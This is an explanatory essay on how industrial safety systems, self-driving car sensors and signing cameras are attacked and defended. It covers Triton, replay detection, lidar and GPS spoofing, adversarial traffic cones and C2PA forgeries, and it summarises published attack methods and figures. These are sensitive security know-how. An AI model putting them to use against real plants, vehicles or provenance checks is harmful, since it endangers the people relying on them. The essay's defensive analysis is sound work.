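Many plants have a second digital system, called a safety instrumented system, whose only job is to shut the process down in an emergency. In June and August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute. The attackers moved through the plant's office and control networks to the safety controllers and changed the firmware in their memory. In August, bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant shut down safely. An investigation then uncovered the malware.

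According to Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), each of these controllers has three processors that run the same program and vote on the result (TRISIS is another name for Triton). Voting protects against a random fault in one processor, but not against someone who loads the same false program onto all three.

The controllers also had a physical key switch that blocks changes to the program when set to "run". The switch can't be operated over a network, so it could have protected against a remote attacker. But at this plant, it was in the "program" position during operation. The FBI now advises plants to audit their keys and to display an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode.

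According to US government analysts quoted by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, disabling a safety system does no harm while the process behaves normally, but could be very damaging if other malware disturbed the process at the same time. Combining the two attacks takes patience, which these attackers seem to have had. CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU's institutions, cites a report that they spent almost a year inside a second facility's networks before reaching the computer that programs its safety system.

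### Adding a secret disturbance

Mo and Sinopoli (2009), in *Secure control against replay attacks*, compare an attacker who replays sensor readings to a burglar who loops a security camera recording. In a plant that runs steadily, old readings have the same statistics as new ones, so a residual test may not detect the replay. They propose that the defender add small random changes to the commands, called a probe signal, and check that the readings respond to them. Replayed readings fail this check because they contain only responses to old changes. Radar and other sensors that emit their own pulses can randomize those pulses for the same reason.

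For example, let x be a tank's deviation from its target temperature, in degrees, with

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + u(t) + e(t) + w(t).

A tenth of the deviation disappears by itself at each step. The controller's correction is u, the probe is e, and w stands for random disturbances. The probe has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the disturbances have one of 0.5. From the reported temperatures z, the defender computes

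r(t) = z(t+1) − 0.9 z(t) − u(t).

If the readings are genuine, r equals e + w, and the average of e × r (the covariance of e and r) approaches the probe's variance, 0.1² = 0.01. If the readings are replayed, r contains an old probe value unrelated to the current one, so the average approaches zero.

A single product e × r has a standard deviation of about 0.05. Averaging N of them divides the noise by √N, so after about 230 samples the gap of 0.01 is three standard errors wide. An alarm that sounds whenever the average falls below 0.005 would then go off for about 7 percent of honest readings and miss about 7 percent of replayed ones. Four times as many samples would reduce each error rate to about one in 700. At one sample per second, the two tests take about 4 and 16 minutes.

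The probe also disturbs the real process. In this example it adds 0.01 to a disturbance variance of 0.25, which makes the variance of the temperature 4 percent larger. For a gap of three standard errors, the test needs 9 × (1 + 0.25 ÷ probe variance) samples, so a weaker probe costs less but takes longer:

| Standard deviation of the probe | Extra variance in the temperature | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
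| 0.05 | 1 percent | about 910 |
| 0.1 | 4 percent | about 230 |
| 0.2 | 16 percent | about 65 |
| 0.5 | 100 percent | 18 |

*Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey of such methods by Liu, Mo and Johansson, gives the general rule that in a plant with many inputs, the loss of control quality and the strength of the alarm signal both grow in proportion to the probe's variance. The defender can therefore look for the combination of inputs that gives the strongest alarm for a given loss.

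Some plants expose a replay without any probe. When a replay begins, the controller's current estimate differs from the one it held when the forger made the recording. Each step multiplies this mismatch by the matrix

(A + BL)(I − KC).

Here A, B and C describe the plant, L is the controller's feedback and K is the weight that its estimator gives to new readings. If repeated multiplication makes the mismatch grow, the residual grows too and triggers the alarm. If the mismatch decays, the chance of an alarm falls back to the ordinary false-alarm rate. In the tank example, the mismatch disappears after one step because the estimator relies entirely on the latest reading.

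### Why a forger cannot imitate the response

A more capable forger could simulate the plant instead of replaying a recording. If the forger knows the controller's rule, they can compute the control input u from the false readings. By adding random disturbances to the simulation, they can then produce readings that no test can distinguish from real ones. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, likewise conclude that passive tests can fail against an adversary who knows the plant's model and can access some of its inputs and outputs.

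Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, prove that a secret probe closes this gap. Write r = e + w + v, where v is whatever the forger adds. The defender applies two tests over a long period:

1. The average of (r − e)² must equal the variance of w, here 0.25.
2. The average of r² must equal the variance of e + w, here 0.26.

Because r − e equals w + v, passing test 1 means that the average of v² plus twice the average of v × w is zero. Passing both tests means that v is uncorrelated with the probe e. Even a forger who watches the real temperature sees only the sum e + w and cannot separate its parts, so any v correlated with w must also be correlated with e. Since v is uncorrelated with e, it is also uncorrelated with w, and the average of v × w is zero. The average of v² must then be zero too.

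The proof holds even if every sensor reading is forged. This is consistent with the majority limit because the forger cannot predict the probe signal, so they cannot forge readings that show the correct response to it.

The guarantee concerns long-run averages, which barely change if a forger falsifies readings only in short bursts. Satchidanandan and Kumar therefore recommend repeating the tests over short windows. In their simulation, the sensor began giving false readings at step 4,500, and the windowed statistic began to rise at about that point. However, they used a probe as strong as the plant's own noise, which makes detection much easier than in the tank example. Their proof requires a probe of that strength if the noise does not follow a bell curve.

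The process must also be stable, as in the earlier tank example, where a false offset fades unless the forger keeps adding to it. An offset does not fade in the level of a water tank that just accumulates inflow minus outflow, because the coefficient is 1 instead of 0.9. Suppose a forger gradually raises the reported level by 5 units over 1,000 steps, with the same noise as before. This shifts the average of r by 0.005, about a third of its standard error. Afterwards the offset remains but no longer affects r, so the tests will never find it.

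### Who can learn the probe

Satchidanandan and Kumar assume that the device driving the valve or motor has not been compromised and adds the probe itself, that the network is secure, and that the defender knows the plant's equations. They cite Stuxnet as motivation but attribute its 21-second replay to the speed attack, a claim Langner calls the most common technical misconception about the malware. Stuxnet could have defeated a probe generated in the infected controller, because the malware would have had access to it and could have added the expected response to the recording. To work at Natanz, the probe would have had to come from a separate device that also received the sensor signals directly.

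Liu and colleagues report that the basic scheme also fails against adversaries who learn how the plant responds to commands. As a countermeasure, *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) proposes varying the parameters of the controller and its estimator over time to make it hard for an eavesdropper to work out the equations.

Other recent work extends probes to more kinds of plant. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) limits how far a probe can push the output of a nonlinear plant. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) covers controllers that give extra weight to large errors. Its method subtracts the known probe before testing, so only replayed readings show a correlation. A forger inside the device that generates the probe would defeat these versions too.

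Liu and colleagues also describe a method that does not disturb the process. Each sensor's output passes through a secret transformation, which the receiver reverses. This protects the channel between them. Malware in the receiving controller could still replay readings to the control room, because it gets them after the transformation is reversed.

### A protected check inside the controller

The check can run in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a car's antilock braking system. The ordinary control program stays outside the protected area because it is large and needs updates. The protected code receives the sensor data first, stores the controller's settings and checks that the wheel's behaviour stays within limits that narrow toward the target. If the behaviour goes outside those limits, a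 second controller that cannot be reached over a network takes over.

The quantity under control is wheel slip, which is 0 for a freely rolling wheel and 1 for a locked one. The target was 0.12. The researchers tampered with the controller in 25 ways, and the check detected the changes after 0.18 to 0.88 seconds. They then simulated braking from 35 to 5 metres per second:

| Target slip set by the attacker | Distance without the check | Distance with the check |
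|---|---|---|
| None (normal operation) | 62.87 m | – |
| 0.1 | 63.63 m | 63.56 m |
| 0.5 | 71.87 m | 64.20 m |
| 0.9 | 90.68 m | 63.87 m |

The check was slowest to detect the mildest attack, but that attack lengthened the braking distance by less than a metre. Longari and colleagues argue that tampering within the limits is harmless because the brakes still work properly. That is reasonable for a single stop, but equipment that wears out over months is more vulnerable to such tampering. Langner thinks the pressure attack at Natanz was meant to make rotors break early without causing a sudden catastrophe.

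The check was tested on a real processor with a simulated car and brakes. It took 502 microseconds per cycle, or 27 with precomputed limits. A typical braking controller has 5,000 microseconds per cycle, so the slower version uses about a tenth of the time available.

CyFence protects the check but does not verify the sensor data that arrive over the car's network. If someone forges the wheel speed before it reaches the processor, the protected code will allow the wrong braking. At Natanz, a check of this kind could have exposed malware that replayed inputs inside the main controller, but it would have accepted false readings from the recalibrated pressure controllers.

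### Sensing wired past the controller

A separate instrument with its own cable and display would have exposed the speed attack. At Natanz, the frequency of the current supplied to each motor set its speed. A clamp around the motor's cable can count the cycles of the current without connecting to the controller. The normal speed was 1,050 turns a second, and the attack changed it to 1,410 or to 2. Even a crude counter would show the difference within a second or two.

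A microphone might have been enough to detect the change in speed, because the faster rotation would have raised the pitch of the rotors by roughly a musical fourth. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard the rotors slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their protective headsets in the centrifuge hall.

A signal splitter can copy a pressure sensor's current to a separate recorder, but it has to sit before any device that the main controller can reconfigure. A copy taken after the pressure controllers would have shown the same false values as the control room. The recorder should also accept no commands from the plant's network. The FBI recommends sending data from safety systems through one-way gateways, which let data out but not in.

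Splitting the signal protects against a controller that reports false readings but not against a sensor that does, because both copies come from the same instrument. A second sensor of a different type gives better protection but costs more. Either way, someone has to act when the readings disagree. Natanz had so many breakdowns that its screens routinely showed failed centrifuges, and staff in such a plant could easily dismiss one more alarm as a faulty gauge.

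### Devices that act on physics alone

Some safety devices work without a sensor reading or an operator. In a relief valve, a spring holds a disc against an opening, and the spring's force cannot be changed over a network. If the opening has an area of 5 square centimetres and the spring pushes with 500 newtons, the valve opens when the pressure inside is 10 bar above the pressure outside.

A traditional overspeed trip on a steam turbine uses a small weight that a spring holds inside the shaft, slightly off centre. The outward force on the weight is m r ω², where m is its mass, r its distance from the axis and ω the speed of rotation. For 100 grams at one centimetre, the force is 99 newtons at a normal speed of 3,000 revolutions per minute and 119 newtons at 3,300, which is 10 percent too fast. If the spring is set to give way between those two forces, the weight flies out before the turbine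 reaches 3,300 and strikes a lever that shuts off the steam.

Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* notes that mechanical safety systems limit the damage an attacker can do through a hijacked controller. Dragos similarly notes that Triton could have led to physical destruction only where no physical safeguard prevented it. These devices protect against any remote adversary, but someone on site can tighten a relief valve's spring or close another valve in front of its opening. They can also seize from corrosion, so plants have to test them.

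Mechanical safety devices would have only partly protected the centrifuges at Natanz. The gas in them turns solid at about 100 millibar, a tenth of atmospheric pressure, so a relief valve that vents to the open air would never have opened. A working valve would have needed to vent into a vacuum and respond to very small forces. An overspeed trip would have stopped the run at 84,600 revolutions per minute but not the slowdown to 120, which endangered the rotors by taking them through speeds at which they vibrate. An attacker who knows the one limit a mechanical trip enforces can look for ways to cause damage without crossing it.

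### Analog backups for digital protection

A simple electrical circuit can sometimes provide protection where a spring or a weight cannot. In a digital protection system, one software error could disable every channel at once. A policy adopted in 1993 by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, requires applicants to analyse such failures. If a failure of this kind could disable a safety function, the plant needs a different means of protection that is unlikely to fail for the same reason. The control room must also have displays and manual controls that do not depend on the safety computers.

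The policy requires diversity but not analog equipment, although analog circuits are an obvious choice because they run no software. Britain went further with the EPR, a large pressurized-water reactor. After the British nuclear regulator questioned how much the design relied on computers, the designers added a safety system that uses no computers. The NRC has since become more flexible, and in 2023 it began to let applicants use a risk analysis to argue that they need no automatic backup.

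Regulators wrote these rules with accidents in mind, but malware like Triton also cannot reprogram a circuit that has no software. Such a circuit can still receive false readings from its sensor. A separate NRC rule, for accidents in which the control rods fail to drop, requires backup equipment in pressurized-water reactors to be diverse from the main system, but only from the sensor's output onward. The backup may therefore share a sensor with the main system, and anyone who can falsify that sensor's readings can compromise both.

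## Self-driving vehicles: when several kinds of sensor are fooled together

A self-driving car can check its own readings better than most machines because it observes the same road through several physical effects. Most developers combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and many add radar. According to *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), researchers widely regard this combination as a general defence. They assume that a forger cannot fool every sensor at once, so the car can always fall back on one that still works correctly. That leaves open whether a single trick could fool several sensors, and whether the car would follow the accurate sensor if it disagreed with the rest.

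### What each sensor measures

A camera records the light arriving from each direction, and a neural network finds and labels the objects in the picture. The picture has enough detail to read a road sign, but it does not give distance directly, and cameras work poorly in the dark.

Lidar sends out pulses of infrared laser light and times the echoes. An echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds comes from a surface 30 metres away. Measurements in many directions produce a point cloud, a set of 3D positions, which another network sorts into objects.

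Radar sends out radio waves that sweep through a range of frequencies, and it measures distance from the difference in frequency between the outgoing signal and an echo. It also measures speed and works in fog and rain, but it shows much less detail than the other two sensors.

The car then has to combine, or fuse, these data. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, distinguish two main designs. Early fusion merges the raw or lightly processed data before the software looks for objects. In late fusion, each sensor's network finds objects separately and the software then matches the results, for example by checking whether the box around an object in the lidar data overlaps a box in the camera image.

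### Attacks on a single sensor

Attacks on cameras mostly change how objects look. Stickers or projected light can make a network misread a stop sign, at least in research systems. According to daily.dev's summary of 2025 research on commercial sign-reading systems, some published attacks succeeded every time against one particular function but did not work in general, partly because these systems store the locations of signs they have detected.

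A forger can make a radar measure a false distance by recording its signal and replaying it late. Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* that the forger can control this distance by choosing the delay. Every extra 100 nanoseconds adds 15 metres.

Lidar has received the most attention. A forger's laser can overpower the real echoes to add or remove objects. Early experiments took place indoors or in car parks, from no more than 15 metres away and at no more than 5 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built equipment that could aim at a lidar 110 metres away on a car driving at 60 km/h. They hid an obstacle with a success rate of at least 96 percent until the car was 20 metres from it, which they give as the car's braking distance.

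Sato and colleagues also made a test vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, crash into an imitation parked car. According to their project page, that removal test took place at 5 km/h on a private road. The experiments therefore show that a forger can blind a lidar at road speed and that a blinded vehicle can crash, but they do not show a blinded vehicle crashing at road speed. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds that such a collision requires lidar to dominate the sensor fusion.

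Lidar can also be attacked without a laser. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) manipulated lidar output with electromagnetic interference. According to their abstract, the receiving circuit, the internal monitoring sensors and the parts that steer the beam can all pick up interference, even after strict compatibility testing. This weakness may be shared, since the same interference might also reach the circuits of neighbouring sensors. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used ordinary mirrors, which transmit nothing, to make the Autoware driving software detect false obstacles and miss real ones.

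Many researchers who demonstrate such attacks recommend sensor fusion as a defense. But of the 48 studies Khan and colleagues reviewed, only seven attacked a system that combines sensors, and only 15 included real-world tests.

### A traffic cone that neither sensor reported

Cao and colleagues looked for a single physical change that would affect both camera and lidar, and chose to alter an object's shape. A dent moves the points that lidar records and also changes the shading in a camera image. Starting from computer models of ordinary objects, they searched for small changes of shape that made both the camera and lidar networks fail to detect the objects. The changes moved points on the surface by an average of about 3.4 cm, so the result looked like a slightly worn traffic cone.

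They tested networks from Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, and a camera network used in Autoware.

| Test | Ordinary object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| Cone, bench or toy car drawn into 100 recorded road scenes | Detected every time | Both networks missed it in 91 to 100 percent of scenes |
| 75 cm cube on a real road, lidar only | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
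| Cone at 15 percent of full size, real camera and lidar | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Both networks missed it at 18 of 20 positions |
| Full-size cone and an Apollo car at 30 km/h, in a simulator | No collision in 100 runs | A collision in each of 100 runs |

In these tests, both sensors correctly recorded light reflected from a real object, and nobody sent them a false signal. The weakness was in the networks that interpreted the recordings. Random dents of about the same size fooled both networks only 8 percent of the time, so the attack's success depended on finding particular shapes that both misread. The two sensors use different physics, but learned software interprets the readings from each, and the same object could exploit the software for both.

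The experiment has limits. The researchers had full knowledge of the networks, although objects designed for one pair of networks also fooled other pairs about 75 percent of the time. They did not test a complete car on a real road. They studied only systems that fuse separate detections by fixed rules, so the results may not apply to fusion by a neural network.

Software defences helped only partly. Smoothing the input reduced the attack's success rate from 100 to 66 percent, and retraining one camera network on altered objects reduced it to 69 percent. Cao and colleagues expect adding radar to make the attack harder but not impossible, since an object's shape also affects its radar echo.

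A cruder use of the lidar data might have worked better. The altered cone was still a solid, metre-high object in the middle of the lane, and it returned echoes. A program that brakes for any such cluster of echoes does not need to recognise a cone, so this attack would probably not defeat it. But the program would also brake for some harmless things, such as a cloud of steam.

Khan and colleagues tried the opposite deception, making a system that uses early fusion detect a pedestrian who does not exist. They inserted a picture of a pedestrian into recorded camera images and a matching cluster of points into the lidar data. They report that consistent false data can produce a confident detection. They built no physical equipment, so the simulation does not show whether a forger could produce such data on a road. They list several obstacles to building it, including the filters that block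 most infrared light in car cameras.

### When fusion rejects the honest reading

A car also has to know its own position, to within centimetres to stay in its lane. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) studied Apollo's positioning software, which combines satellite navigation, inertial sensors and lidar scans matched to a stored map. The forger in their study can spoof the satellite signals but cannot interfere with the lidar.

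Apollo uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the position and then corrects the prediction with each new reading. For a single coordinate, the filter moves toward the reading by the fraction

K = P / (P + R),

where P is the variance of the prediction (its typical error squared) and R is the variance of the reading. The filter treats a reading as an outlier if

(reading − prediction)² / (P + R) > 3.841,

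a limit that about 5 percent of honest readings would exceed by chance. These two rules limit what a forger can achieve in one step, but the limit depends heavily on how certain the filter is. The following figures are illustrative and assume that the satellite position has a typical error of 10 cm.

| | Confident filter | Unsure filter |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the prediction | 5 cm | 30 cm |
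| Largest forged jump that passes the outlier test | 22 cm | 62 cm |
| Share of the jump that the filter adopts | 20 percent | 90 percent |
| Resulting error | 4 cm | 56 cm |

After the large jump, the filter estimates that its new position is accurate to about 9 cm. If the lidar is temporarily performing poorly, with a typical error of 30 cm, its next genuine reading moves the estimate back by only about 5 cm. If another forged position pushes the estimate more than 62 cm from the true position, the filter starts to reject the genuine lidar readings as outliers. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

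They first searched for the most damaging forgery possible within ten seconds. With noise-free simulated readings, it never moved the position estimate by more than 8 cm. In 76 percent of the periods they examined in a real recording from Sunnyvale, California, the error stayed below the 90 cm needed to leave a local road. Fusion therefore gives real protection most of the time. But in 14 percent of the periods the error passed two metres, and in all of these it grew exponentially. The position estimate from the filter or the lidar was typically uncertain at the time.

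A forger who follows the car can keep trying until such a period occurs. On six recorded drives, with two minutes for each attempt and well-chosen settings, the attack pushed the estimate far enough to take the car off the road at least 97 percent of the time and into the oncoming lane at least 91.3 percent. With settings found in advance by a practical method, the rates fell to 84.2 and 80.7 percent. These results come from recordings and simulation, not from spoofing a real self-driving car.

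Shen (2021) wrote that the team had informed 29 companies, of which 17 had begun to investigate and one was working on a fix. *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) later refined the attack, finding that fused positioning is more vulnerable when a car pulls away from a standstill or cruises at high speed.

Giving the lidar more weight would create a different problem, because a forger can also spoof the position calculated from lidar data. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world demonstration of this attack on a robot travelling a long distance. Its successor, *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), extended the attack to city streets and indoor spaces, where the many distinctive features had often caused earlier attempts to fail.

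### Averaging, voting and vetoes

A Kalman filter is a weighted average with an outlier test, and averaging lets false readings dilute a correct one. Suppose a car brakes when its sensors' average confidence in an obstacle exceeds 0.5. If a forger reduces the camera's and lidar's confidence to 0.05 each while the radar's is 0.95, the average is 0.35 and the car does not brake.

Voting completely ignores a single false reading but fails once most of the readings are forged, as with the thermometers. Fang and colleagues point out that software trained to detect abnormal data does not solve this, because a forger can substitute a different track that is also normal.

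A veto lets one sensor trigger an action regardless of the others. For example, radar could trigger the brakes whatever the camera and lidar report. This helps if the forger cannot fake the radar's readings, but every false alarm from the radar then stops the car.

To compare the rules, suppose that each of the three sensors misses one in 100 real obstacles and reports a false obstacle in one out of every 1,000 kilometres. Suppose also that each kilometre is a single decision and that the sensors' errors are independent.

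| The car brakes if | False alarms in 100,000 km | Obstacles missed normally | Obstacles missed if a forger hides them from camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two sensors report an obstacle | 0.3 | 1 in 3,400 | All |
| Radar reports one, or camera and lidar both do | 100 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Any sensor reports one | 300 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |

Without a forger, voting looks clearly best because it has almost no false alarms and misses very few obstacles. A developer who tests only against ordinary faults would probably choose it. The radar veto causes about 300 times as many false alarms as voting, and its main benefit appears only under attack.

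Assuming independent errors also makes voting look more reliable than it is. If heavy spray or another shared cause hides one obstacle in 200 from both camera and lidar, voting misses about one obstacle in 190 instead of one in 3,400. The radar veto still misses only about one in 4,000.

If the radar alone reports an obstacle, its veto could make the car slow down gently instead of making an emergency stop. This would give the other sensors more time and make a false alarm much less harmful. Otherwise, a forger who can spoof the radar could stop the car at will, and Cao and colleagues point out that a car that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind.

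A similar rule can apply to positioning. Nagata and colleagues compared the motion reported by the lidar with the motion measured by inertial sensors, and found that this detects lidar spoofing and reduces the resulting error. The inertial sensors are independent of the lidar because a laser aimed at it does not affect them. But they drift, so a slow spoofed shift can go unnoticed, as with satellite spoofing.

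### Switching the emitter off at random

Lidar and radar are active sensors, which emit energy and measure what comes back, so it is possible to test whether an echo is genuine. PyCRA, a method that Shoukry and colleagues first presented in 2015, does this by switching off the sensor's emission at random moments. A real object only reflects, so its echo must disappear, and any signal that persists comes from another source. The method works like a probe signal in a plant, but inside the sensor.

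A careful forger will stop transmitting as soon as the sensor goes silent, but no equipment can react instantly. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that relies on this delay. The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade, and in one of the paper's examples it faded 15 times more slowly than the forger's. The method therefore uses a model of the sensor to predict the fading signal, and raises an alarm if the average squared difference between the measured and predicted signals over the silent period exceeds a threshold. A silence lasts only milliseconds, and a car at 60 km/h moves less than 2 cm in one millisecond, so the interruption has little effect.

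The researchers tested this in more than 30 experiments on a magnetic sensor of the kind that measures wheel speed for antilock brakes. A coil beside the sensor imitated a forger trying to report a false speed. With 10,000 samples a second, the method reliably separated attacked signals from normal ones if the forger took at least 500 to 700 microseconds to stop. With 30,000 samples a second, 100 to 200 microseconds was enough. Recovering the true wheel speed during an attack required a longer delay of 10 to 15 milliseconds.

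They also proposed a "confusion phase", in which the sensor comes back on weakly before returning to full strength. Noise makes a weak signal harder to notice, so the forger reacts later. They calculated that reducing the signal's amplitude to a third makes this delay nine times as long.

Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) published a reply, *Sampling Race*. They applied PyCRA to a medical drop counter, which uses infrared light to count the drops in an infusion, and bypassed the defence completely with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple parts. According to KAIST's summary of the paper, the forger could react in 2.8 microseconds, while a sensor that takes 200,000 samples a second takes one only every 5 microseconds. The false signal can therefore be gone before the next sample, and the confusion phase does not prevent this.

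Both results are credible because they concern different hardware. Shoukry and colleagues assumed that a magnetic coil strong enough for an attack needs much longer than 200 microseconds to switch off. An infrared diode switches off far faster. In their tests, the false signal took roughly three to seven samples to fade. On that basis, detecting an attacker who uses the diode would require 1 to 2.5 million samples a second, and a faster attacker would require even more. PyCRA therefore protects a wheel-speed sensor well but an optical one much less. Shin and colleagues conclude that no robust defence works for active sensors in general. They suggest shielding the sensor, which is impossible if it needs a view of the road, or adding sensors of other types.

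Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random, which defeats forgers who need to know where the lidar will scan next. Some also mark their pulses with a "fingerprint", which Sato and colleagues believe is the interval between two consecutive pulses. Manufacturers introduced fingerprinting to stop lidars from interfering with each other, but it also blocks many false echoes. Sato and colleagues still removed at least 96 percent of the points in the targeted area on three commercial lidars, including with fingerprinting, because a rapid stream of false pulses sometimes matches such a simple pattern by chance. A more complex pattern would either shorten the lidar's range or need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

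Even a perfect fingerprint would prove only that the light came from the lidar itself. A mirror returns the lidar's own pulses, and so does an altered traffic cone. Shoukry and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that nobody has tampered with the object being measured, partly because someone would notice a change to the surroundings. This assumption is reasonable for a gear inside a wheel, but much less so for a public road. The 105 people who were shown Cao and colleagues' cone generally found it no more suspicious than an ordinary one.

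## Cameras that sign their pictures

Photographs can also serve as sensor readings. An insurer may judge damage from a picture, and a bank may compare a customer's selfie with a passport. A person or program that has only the picture is in a weak position, because a forger controls every pixel and there is no trusted measurement to check the picture against.

If real and forged pictures are equally common, no examiner can be right more often than

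½ (1 + d),

where d measures how much the two kinds of picture differ statistically. It is 1 if they never look alike and 0 if they are indistinguishable. Early AI pictures had malformed hands and garbled lettering, which made d large. Better generators reduce it, and a developer can also train a generator against a known detector. Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, open-source image detectors scored 45 percent lower than on earlier test sets.

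A signing camera gives the examiner something besides pixels, namely an attestation of where they came from.

### One photograph under C2PA

Most cameras that sign their pictures follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Google's Pixel 10 phones sign every picture taken with their built-in camera app.

The phone's security chip, the Titan M2, generates and stores the key. According to Red Hot Cyber, the chip's attestation lets Google check both the hardware and the app before it issues a certificate for the key. The phone uses each key for only one photo.

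When the owner takes a picture, the phone converts the sensor's data into a JPEG file. The app hashes the picture and puts the hash in a manifest, a record attached to the file that also states details such as how and when the picture was made. The phone signs the manifest with the protected key. The time comes from a secure clock inside the phone, so the phone can timestamp pictures offline.

If the owner then crops the picture, the pixels no longer match the first hash. C2PA-compatible editing software therefore adds a second manifest, which lists the crop, contains a new hash and refers back to the first manifest. The software signs this manifest, so a viewer now has to trust the software as well as the camera. Apple (2026) criticizes C2PA for this, arguing that a compromise anywhere in the editing chain can go unnoticed.

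To verify the picture, a viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature. It traces the certificate back to an issuer on its list of trusted issuers, and should check whether the certificate has been revoked. Because certificates expire, the software also needs a trustworthy signing time to tell whether the certificate was valid when the camera signed the picture.

### Which devices sign

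C2PA's conformance programme rates how well a product protects this process. Google (2025) reports that the Pixel 10's camera app has Assurance Level 2, the highest level the programme defines.

In May 2026, Sony listed ten camera models that can sign still pictures. Leica, Canon and Nikon have also adopted the standard, according to PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27*. The Phoblographer reports that Leica uses a dedicated signing chip, while most other makers add the function through firmware.

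Using the C2PA format doesn't imply any particular level of assurance. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes a free default certificate that produces signatures in the right format but doesn't guarantee that they are valid under C2PA. A photographer who wants that guarantee needs a certificate that meets the standard's trust-list requirements. Sony doesn't state an assurance level for its cameras.

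The iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, announced in September 2026, sign pictures through Apple's own system, called Reference Image, instead of C2PA.

### Nikon's nine days

Nikon launched its authenticity service for the Z6III camera on 27 August 2025 and suspended it on 5 September. The Z6III can combine several exposures into one picture. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reports that the camera would sign the result even if one of the source pictures was unsigned. Adam Horshack, a Z6III owner, later used the flaw to get a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. He did not need to break the cryptography, because the designers had assumed that the camera would sign only what its own sensor had just captured.

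Suspending the service stopped new users from installing certificates but left existing ones in place. Nikon then revoked all of them, including those of photographers who had done nothing wrong. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that revocation has an effect only if the checking software looks for it, and heise's *Photo news* reports that other checking sites went on accepting the false pictures. The service was still disabled nearly a year later, on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

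### Signing at the sensor

The Pixel failed in a similar way despite its higher rating. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-made picture that validated as an unedited Pixel photo. This was possible because someone who takes over the phone's operating system can have it sign any file.

Apple's design signs the picture before it reaches the operating system. In the special camera mode, the image sensor restarts in a restricted state and signs the raw pixel data immediately after capture. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that each sensor generates its own key pair on the factory line and never releases the private key. Malware on the phone can delete the signed data or block it from being sent, but any change to the data would invalidate the signature.

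If the owner wants a viewable picture, the phone uploads the signed raw data to Apple's servers, which check it, do the minimum processing and sign the result. Apple says outside experts can inspect the software that does this. The servers also run an AI model that scores whether the raw data looks like the output of a real Apple sensor. This model is an estimator too, but it only supplements the signature.

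Apple also sets earliest and latest limits on the capture time. The phone fetches a signed time token about every 15 minutes and includes the latest one in the picture's data, so the picture cannot be older than the token. After the capture, the phone requests another token to set the upper limit. A picture taken at 14:10 might carry the limits 14:00 and 14:11. If the phone had no connection from 9:00 to 17:00, the limits would be at least eight hours apart, and a forger would have a much wider range of false times to choose from.

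### A genuine photograph of a screen

None of these signatures shows that the scene in front of the lens is real. A forger can display a false picture on a good television and photograph it, and the camera will sign the result. *Scoop* (Liu, Farrukh and colleagues, 2025) calls this a recapture attack. In its study, 43 people were told how original and recaptured photos differ, then shown eight of each. They classified 50.15 percent correctly, no better than chance. They identified 44 percent of the recaptures. The paper reports that they mistook 56 percent of the originals for recaptures, but the overall score implies 44 percent.

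One way to detect the screen is to measure depth, which some phones can do with a time-of-flight sensor that works much like a car's lidar. A television is flat even when it shows a long street, but walls and floors are flat too, so flatness alone proves little. Liu and colleagues therefore compare two depth maps, one from the sensor and one from a learned model that estimates distances from the photograph alone. Where the sensor measures a flat surface but the model estimates depth, as it would for a pictured street, the software marks that part of the picture as suspicious.

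They tested the method on 122 scenes, using televisions, a projector and life-size cardboard figures for the recaptures.

| Phone | Recaptures detected | Ordinary scenes wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 14 Pro | 95 percent | about 2 percent |
| iPhone 14 Pro, coarser depth map | 91 percent | 18 percent |
| Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus | 74 percent | 18 percent |

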